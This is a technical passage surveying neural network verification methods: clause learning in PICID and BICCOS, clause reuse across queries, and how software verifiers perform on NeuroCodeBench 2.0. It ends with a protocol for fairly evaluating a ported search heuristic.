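Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, find out which splits mattered by examining the proof that the subproblem is empty. They use Farkas' lemma, which says that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply the inequalities by suitable weights and add them to get a contradiction such as 0 < −1. A linear programming solver can produce these weights as it works. Any inequality with weight zero played no part in the contradiction.

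In the example, a counterexample needs a pre-activation of c above 0.8. The verifier has already derived that a is at most 1, so

0.8 < a − 2b − 0.5 ≤ 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5,

which is a contradiction. It uses two bounds, and PICID traces each one back to its origin:

- b ≥ 0 holds for every ReLU, so it adds nothing to the clause.
- a ≤ 1 follows from x ≤ 1, which follows from the decision to make b inactive. That decision goes into the clause.

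The proof doesn't use the decision to make neuron a active, so PICID leaves that decision out of the clause. The clause depends on which proof the solver finds. A different proof could have used a = x, which holds only because a is active, and the clause would then have included both neurons. PICID therefore tries to remove unnecessary steps from the proof before it extracts the clause.

The procedure for removing them comes from an earlier paper, *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025). It reduced the average size of proofs by 37 to 82 percent, while verification took 7 to 20 percent longer. Many of the bounds a verifier derives are evidently not needed for its conclusion.

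PICID combines the verifier Marabou with CaDiCaL, a solver for propositional logic. CaDiCaL manages the clauses and proposes phases, and Marabou checks whether these phases allow a counterexample. When Marabou finds that they don't, it returns a clause. The next table compares PICID with a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format. Each cell gives the number of counterexamples found and the number of properties proved.

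| Benchmark | Queries | Marabou | PICID | PICID, 16 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 180 | 40 / 82 | 42 / 95 | 45 / 110 |
| Language classifiers | 1,080 | 578 / 202 | 620 / 246 | 632 / 263 |
| Handwritten digits | 540 | 36 / 165 | 25 / 209 | 54 / 215 |

On one core, PICID was on average 2.3 to 5 times as fast as Marabou when the property held. When there was a counterexample, its average speed ranged from 0.66 to 2.9 times Marabou's, and it found fewer counterexamples on the digit networks. This difference is expected because clauses only exclude cases.

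Part of the gain may come from better splits rather than from the clauses, because PICID also uses a rule from propositional solvers to choose phases. Writing the proofs also made Marabou 1.18 to 1.6 times slower on properties that hold. NeuralSAT, which learns clauses but uses stronger bounds and less detailed proofs, solved all 180 collision avoidance problems.

#### Shortening by trial

BICCOS, a method by Zhou and colleagues that is part of α,β-CROWN, shortens clauses by testing whether some splits can be removed. It records how much each split improved the output bound, removes some of the splits that helped least, and calculates the bound again. If the property still holds, the remaining splits form a shorter clause, which BICCOS tries to shorten further. Each attempt requires another bound calculation. PICID avoids this by using the existing proof.

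BICCOS turns each clause into a linear inequality, as Venus does with implications. Each neuron has a variable δ that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive, so the clause "neurons 1 and 3 are not both inactive" becomes δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1. In the relaxed problem, where each δ can be any number from 0 to 1, this inequality can tighten the output bound even before the verifier splits on either neuron. A propositional solver can use the clause only after it has assigned a phase to one of the two neurons.

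The method also searches the tree breadth-first, because subproblems near the root have fewer splits and so yield shorter clauses. The opposite order helps to find counterexamples. Before the main search, the method grows several shallow trees with different splits, since a clause from one tree can be useful in another even if it lists every split in its subproblem.

The next table shows how many properties α,β-CROWN proved without extra inequalities, with general-purpose ones from a mixed-integer solver, and with BICCOS. The last column gives an upper limit on how many are provable.

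| Benchmark | None | General-purpose | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, 2022 | 70 | 69 | 72 | 95 |
| CIFAR-100, 2024 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet, 2024 | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks have between 14.4 and 31.6 million parameters, too many for the mixed-integer solver to help. BICCOS still produced a few more proofs on each set. The gains were sometimes larger on smaller networks. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, the share of images proven robust rose from 47.5 to 54.5 percent, against an upper limit of 65 percent.

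Restarting the search is another way to get more use out of a clause. NeuralSAT restarts after a certain number of subproblems or seconds, keeps its clauses and splits on the neurons in a different order. In a verifier that learns no clauses, a restart would only change the order of the splits. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) reports that using clauses and restarts together increased the number of problems solved on a difficult benchmark by 53 percent.

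### Carrying clauses to the next query

Many analyses run a series of similar queries on one network. For example, to find the largest image change a classifier tolerates, a tool may test a change of 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.075. According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, clauses learned in one query remain valid in a later one when every input the later query allows was also allowed in the earlier one, and every output that violates the later property also violates the earlier one. Clauses learned at 0.1 are therefore valid at 0.05 and 0.075, but those learned at 0.05 cannot be used at 0.075.

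Because clauses depend on the condition on outputs, they are less reusable across properties than implications between neurons. In the running example, the clause "b is active in every counterexample" holds for the properties c ≤ 0.8 and c ≤ 0.9. It fails for c ≤ 0.3, because x = 0.9 is a counterexample with b inactive and c = 0.4. The implication "if b is active, a is active" holds for all three properties.

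The method, built into Marabou, loads the old clauses into CaDiCaL at the start of each query. At each subproblem, it gives CaDiCaL all the phases known so far, including those fixed by the bounds. CaDiCaL may then find a contradiction, which ends the subproblem, or derive more phases. A smaller input set usually has more stable neurons, so an old clause can take effect after fewer splits than it took to learn.

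| Task | Time without reuse (s) | Time with reuse (s) | Clauses recorded | Times they had an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest tolerated change to a digit | 315.6 | 233.5 | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Spacecraft docking, inputs split into parts | 84.1 | 43.9 | 7.9 | 1.7 |

On average, reuse made the first task 1.35 times as fast and the second 1.92 times as fast. It also increased the number of digits solved within the time limit from 160 to 185 out of 1,000.

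A third experiment looked for small sets of pixels that determine how a network classifies a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any reusable clauses. For those, the tool recorded 92 clauses per image, but they had an effect only about twice per image, and the final sets were only half a percent smaller than without them. Recording clauses helped the tool reach small sets sooner, although in the first 20 seconds or so it was sometimes slightly behind the version that didn't record them.

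### Whether dense connections make clauses too long

A clause with k phases excludes one in 2ᵏ candidate patterns, which is a quarter of them for two phases and less than one in a million for 20. Clause learning could therefore fail on networks just because the clauses are too long.

A clause only has to include phases that the search has decided, because the bound for an undecided neuron covers both phases. A clause can therefore never be longer than the number of splits on the way to the subproblem, even in a fully connected network, where a late neuron depends on nearly every earlier one. Clauses can still come close to that limit, because each split changes the bounds of many other neurons, and a proof that uses enough of these bounds will depend on nearly every split.

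The evidence suggests this happens often but not always. Not every derived bound is necessary, since Isac and colleagues could remove much of their proofs and BICCOS found splits to cancel. Yet clauses seldom take effect. Stored clauses had an effect 8.2 times per 107 in the digit experiment, and Davis and Wu's checks against their implication graph succeeded only 1 to 7 percent of the time. The digit experiment overstates the problem, because its clauses list every split by design. Shortening them remains future work.

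A clause that rarely takes effect can still be worth storing, because a contradiction near the root removes a large part of the tree and a lookup is much faster than a bound calculation. Clauses would probably speed up verification of a dense network by 1.3 to 5 times. None of these experiments varied connection density, so they don't show how much better clauses would work on a sparse network.

### Signs that pruning is failing

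Loose bounds weaken the other methods for ruling out patterns, and bounds tend to get looser from layer to layer. If the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights add up to 5, interval bounds can become five times as wide at every layer, or about 3,000 times as wide between the first layer and the sixth. One can detect this by running the network on a few thousand allowed inputs and counting the neurons in each layer that take both phases. If the bounds leave the phases of 45 of 50 neurons open in the sixth layer but only 10 change phase in the sample, the bounds are probably too loose there. Tightening them is then a better use of effort than learning clauses.

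A useful measure for clauses is their length after shortening, divided by the number of splits that led to the subproblem. If this ratio stays close to 1, the clauses will hardly prune the current tree, and the time spent shortening them is wasted. They may still be worth keeping for a restart or a later query.

A tool may also spend most of its solver time on infeasible cases. When path enumeration checks both phases of each neuron in turn, at least one phase must be feasible, so at most half the queries can be infeasible. If more than half are infeasible, the tool is building combinations of phases before checking them, as in the experiment that did not finish in five days.

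In a branch and bound proof, every finished subproblem is free of counterexamples, so the ones to count as wasted are those that contain no inputs at all. Bound calculations can miss that a subproblem is empty and return an output range for it, and the verifier may then keep splitting it. To avoid this, NeuralSAT first uses a linear program to check whether the decided phases are compatible. If many subproblems turn out to be empty, looking for dependencies between neurons before the search is likely to help.

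## Running software verifiers on network code

Most of the evidence so far comes from tools built or adapted for neural networks. Manino and colleagues tested more directly how well program analysis works on networks. They ran unmodified software verifiers on networks written as C code, using a benchmark called NeuroCodeBench 2.0. The verifiers solved few of the problems that involve whole networks, but path explosion explains only some of these failures.

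### The benchmark

NeuroCodeBench 2.0 contains 912 C programs. Each program takes unknown inputs from an allowed set, runs a function, layer or network on them, and calls an error function if the result violates a specified property. The verifier has to determine whether any allowed input leads to that call. The property holds in 450 programs and fails in the other 462.

Manino and colleagues established these answers in advance. For some functions and networks with one input, they ran the code on every possible 32-bit number in the allowed range. Other answers follow from how they constructed the network. They also translated 331 problems from the 2022 network verification competition into C. Where a property was violated, they checked that a known counterexample still worked in the C code. For the 125 problems whose properties hold, they had to trust the verdicts of specialised network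 verifiers.

They tested eight verifiers that regularly compete in SV-COMP, the annual software verification competition, and used the settings each tool's developers chose for the 2024 competition. Each run had 900 seconds of processor time, four cores and 15 GB of memory.

### Correct and incorrect verdicts

On average, the eight verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11 percent of the programs and an incorrect one on 3 percent. The next table shows the three verifiers with the most correct verdicts and the average for all eight, with incorrect verdicts in brackets.

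| Category | Programs | CBMC | ESBMC | Pinaka | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 69 (7) | 72 | 59 (13) | 42% (4%) |
| Activation functions | 57 | 23 (33) | 27 | 19 (36) | 25% (16%) |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 22 (33) | 25 | 22 (33) | 16% (14%) |
| Recurrent networks without ReLUs | 80 | 36 (24) | 0 | 0 | 5.9% (3.8%) |
| ReLU: limited slope | 108 | 55 | 16 | 14 | 9.8% |
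| ReLU: logical formulas | 96 | 41 (24) | 16 | 1 | 7.6% (4.4%) |
| ReLU: polynomial approximation | 96 | 45 | 6 | 0 | 6.6% |
| ReLU: reinforcement learning | 296 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 3% |
| ReLU: probability density | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The last five rows cover the 631 programs that contain whole ReLU networks. On these programs, the eight tools averaged 5.4 percent correct verdicts and 0.7 percent incorrect ones. CBMC gave 221 of the correct verdicts, ESBMC 38 and Pinaka 15, and the other five tools gave none.

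Most of CBMC's 221 correct verdicts on ReLU networks reported violations. It correctly reported 305 violations in the whole benchmark, and only 106 violated properties lie outside the ReLU rows. It therefore found at least 199 of the 356 violations in ReLU networks, but proved at most 22 of the 275 properties that hold for them.

Some of those reports were probably correct only by chance. For the networks built from logical formulas, CBMC also reported violations of 24 of the 48 properties that hold. When Manino and colleagues ran the code on the supposed counterexamples, the outputs satisfied the properties.

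### Failures unrelated to paths

Nearly all the incorrect verdicts came within a few seconds, and almost a third of the runs without a verdict ended that quickly too. Path explosion would normally cause long runs, so these failures need another explanation.

One cause is missing code for mathematical functions. In the benchmark, 180 programs call functions such as the exponential or hyperbolic tangent from C's standard library, but none of the 631 ReLU network programs do. CBMC lets most of these calls return any number, sometimes within a plausible range, and then finds counterexamples that rely on impossible values. Manino and colleagues supplied C code for the functions from a library called MUSL, which reduced CBMC's incorrect verdicts from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5. But the tools then had more code to analyse, and CBMC reached a verdict on only 57 of the 180 programs, down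 from 169.

Other tools stop when they reach code they don't support. CPAChecker reported an error at `memset`, a standard function that fills a block of memory, and 2LS returned "unknown" for 894 of the 912 programs. Across all tools, about one run in seven ended because the verifier ran out of memory.

### How much path explosion explains

More than half of the runs without a verdict used nearly all of their 900 seconds. Path explosion could be responsible, but the two most successful tools, CBMC and ESBMC, don't enumerate paths. They are bounded model checkers, which unroll loops up to a limit and combine all paths into one formula, though this may still leave the solver with exponentially many cases. Pinaka is closer to King's method because it forks at branches and checks whether each path prefix is feasible. It solved 15 of the 631 ReLU problems.

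Manino and colleagues examined ESBMC most closely because it gave the most correct verdicts of the tools that made no errors. On the networks with limited slope, which have two to four inputs and two layers of 4 to 24 ReLUs, ESBMC solved 16 of 108 problems. Ten of these involved layers of width 4. The other six involved wider layers, and all were violations, which are easier because the solver can stop at the first counterexample. ESBMC did not prove that any property held for networks with layers of width 8 or more.

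Such a network has 16 ReLUs and therefore at most 65,536 activation patterns. It probably has about 137 patterns with two inputs and 2,517 with four, based on the sum of binomial coefficients. A tool that enumerated them with linear programs should finish quickly, so the number of paths probably did not stop ESBMC.

ESBMC solved only the six simplest of the 96 problems on the polynomial networks and timed out on the rest, even though these networks have few activation patterns. They have one input, and the largest has 1,024 ReLUs in a single layer, which gives at most 1,025 patterns over the whole number line. There should be far fewer in the interval of length 0.1 that the properties cover.

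A likelier cause is floating-point arithmetic. The solver has to model the rounding in every addition and multiplication bit by bit, rather than solve a linear program for each pattern, so even a single path can be hard. Manino and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which software verifiers could not prove that two matrix multiplication algorithms were equivalent for inputs larger than 10 × 10 × 10. Matrix multiplication has no branches that depend on the input, so path explosion cannot have caused that failure.

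The networks built from logical formulas, which resemble those in the NP-hardness proof, do have an exponential number of feasible paths. To keep each of its n inputs at 0 or 1, such a network computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x. That expression is zero only when x is 0 or 1. These n ReLUs depend on different inputs, so all 2ⁿ combinations of their phases occur. ESBMC solved all 12 problems with five variables and four of the 12 with eight, but none of the larger ones, which have up to 144.

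Even here, the number of paths may not be the first obstacle. ESBMC's memory use rose with network size at first, but fell to almost nothing for networks with more than about 6,000 parameters. Manino and colleagues think ESBMC probably ran out of time on the larger networks while it was still translating the program into a formula, which takes less memory than solving the formula.

A heuristic against path explosion would therefore not have made most of these runs succeed, so the low scores are weak evidence that such heuristics fail on networks.

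### ESBMC from 2018 to 2026

*NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues, 2023) presented the first version of the benchmark, with 607 properties. All six verifiers tested gave many incorrect verdicts. The benchmark then became part of SV-COMP, and developers fixed many of the errors before the 2024 competition. To see how one tool changed over a longer period, Manino and colleagues ran the ESBMC versions from nine competitions on the newer benchmark.

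| Competition | Correct verdicts | Violated properties reported as holding | Valid properties reported as violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 10 | 73 |
| 2019 | 170 | 34 | 89 |
| 2020 | 166 | 34 | 89 |
| 2021 | 211 | 34 | 81 |
| 2022 | 421 | 234 | 81 |
| 2023 | 436 | 210 | 85 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 | 0 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 | 0 |

The jump in 2022 came from a faulty implementation of k-induction, a proof technique for loops. That year's version of ESBMC reported that the property held in 584 programs, although it holds in only 450. Its developers did not discover the fault until the first NeuroCodeBench appeared.

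The number of verdicts more than doubled, from 326 in 2021 to 736 in 2022. Someone who didn't know the right answers might have attributed the increase to a new heuristic.

### Specialised verifiers on similar problems

The 2026 network verification competition included 100 problems that Manino built from logical formulas in much the same way. The problems had up to 100 variables and a time limit of about 100 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all of them. ESBMC had 900 seconds of processor time for each of its own problems and solved none with more than eight variables.

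The reinforcement learning networks have 4 to 8 inputs and 128 to 512 ReLUs. The closest comparison in the competition is ACAS Xu, with 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within 116 seconds each. The next table compares five specialised verifiers on both sets.

| Tool | ACAS Xu: proved (of 139) | ACAS Xu: violated (of 47) | Formulas: proved (of 50) | Formulas: violated (of 50) |
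|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 50 | 50 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 50 | 50 |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 3 | 28 |
| NNV | 130 | 47 | 0 | 50 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 31 | 34 |

This comparison gives better evidence about path explosion than the software verifiers do. nnenum, which grew out of path enumeration, proved every ACAS Xu property that holds but only three of the formula-based properties. NNV, which also processes sets of inputs layer by layer and can split them exactly, proved none of the formula-based properties. The number of feasible patterns stays manageable with five inputs but not with 100 independent inputs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which use branch and bound and learned clauses, solved both sets. However, the tools differ in many other ways; for example, nnenum ran without a graphics processor.

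SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples by following gradients, then computes bounds without splitting. In the main part of the competition, it found 1,007 violations, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982. It also gave 14 incorrect answers on the formula problems. Its results suggest that many violations are easy to find without a technique for handling path explosion, but that proofs usually need one.

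α,β-CROWN's machine in the competition had 32 virtual processor cores and a graphics processor, whereas each software verifier had four cores. The extra hardware alone is unlikely to explain the difference between eight variables and 100, given how quickly the number of cases grows.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most network verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas software verifiers try to model the rounding in the C code. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.9374999 at the slightly larger input 15.0000029. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic can therefore correctly prove that SoftSign never decreases, while a software verifier can correctly report that the code violates this property.

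Discrepancies of this size matter mainly when a property holds by a tiny margin, but an attacker can amplify them. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect details of their environment, such as numerical precision or the order of additions, and change their behaviour accordingly. With these networks, they could mislead every verifier they tested. They also proved that a verifier can calculate correct bounds on the exact output, accounting for its own rounding errors, and still fail to bound the deployed network's output.

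Ordinary networks seem to cause fewer difficulties. Manino and colleagues translated the competition problems into C and reproduced a counterexample for 206 of the 208 violated properties. They had no comparable way to check the proofs, because networks with several inputs have too many combinations of input values to test.

The competition also treats counterexamples and proofs differently. Since 2026, the organisers have required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly, and they run the network on that input in a fixed software environment. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not penalise a tool that claims a proof on the basis of that result. They do not yet require proofs that another program can check.

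Anyone comparing a software verifier with a network verifier should state which arithmetic each one models. A large difference in speed may come from the arithmetic, so it is weak evidence of how either tool handles paths.

### A fair test of a ported heuristic

A fair test of a single heuristic runs one verifier on the same networks with the heuristic on and off, and keeps the bounds, splitting rule, arithmetic, hardware and time limit the same. Comparing two complete tools rarely shows what the heuristic contributes. If the heuristic also changes which neuron the verifier splits on, a third version with only the new splitting rule can separate the two effects.

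The test can proceed as follows:

1. Choose some problems with known answers. The networks built from logical formulas are suitable, because one can generate them in any size with a known verdict. An incorrect verdict counts as a fault in the heuristic, however much time it saves.
2. Choose other problems by how long the verifier takes without the heuristic. One set in the 2026 competition mixes problems that took α,β-CROWN under 10 seconds, 10 to 100 seconds, 100 to 1,000 seconds, and longer. Problems that SuperSimple can solve need no splitting, so they can show only how much overhead the heuristic adds.
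3. Fix every neuron's phase to the pattern of one allowed input and run the verifier on that single path. If it still times out, the number of paths is not the main obstacle, and the heuristic is unlikely to help.
4. Run both versions on every problem. Record the number of subproblems, the number of solver calls, how many of those calls found a contradiction, the peak memory use and the total time, including any preparation.
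5. Report properties that hold and properties that are violated in separate tables, each with the number solved, the number of incorrect verdicts and the number of timeouts.

Solver calls need to be counted separately from subproblems because one subproblem may need hundreds of calls or none. It is best to compare running times only on problems that both versions solved and to report the rest as counts, because a run that stops at the time limit shows only that the verifier needed at least that long.

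These measurements make it possible to tell different kinds of improvement apart:

| Result with the heuristic | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fewer subproblems and less time on properties that hold | It rules out cases for less than it would take to check them |
| Fewer subproblems but no less time | Using it takes as long as checking the cases it removes |
| As many subproblems but fewer solver calls | It makes each case faster to process |
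| More violations found but no more proofs | It improves the order of the search |

One can also test whether the benefit grows with the number of unstable neurons. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it has more unstable neurons but computes the same function. The property and its answer stay the same, so running both versions of the verifier on the original and rewritten networks shows how the heuristic's benefit changes as the number of possible patterns increases. If the heuristic saves the same fraction of subproblems at every size, it speeds up the search by a constant factor, but the number of subproblems still grows at the same exponential rate.
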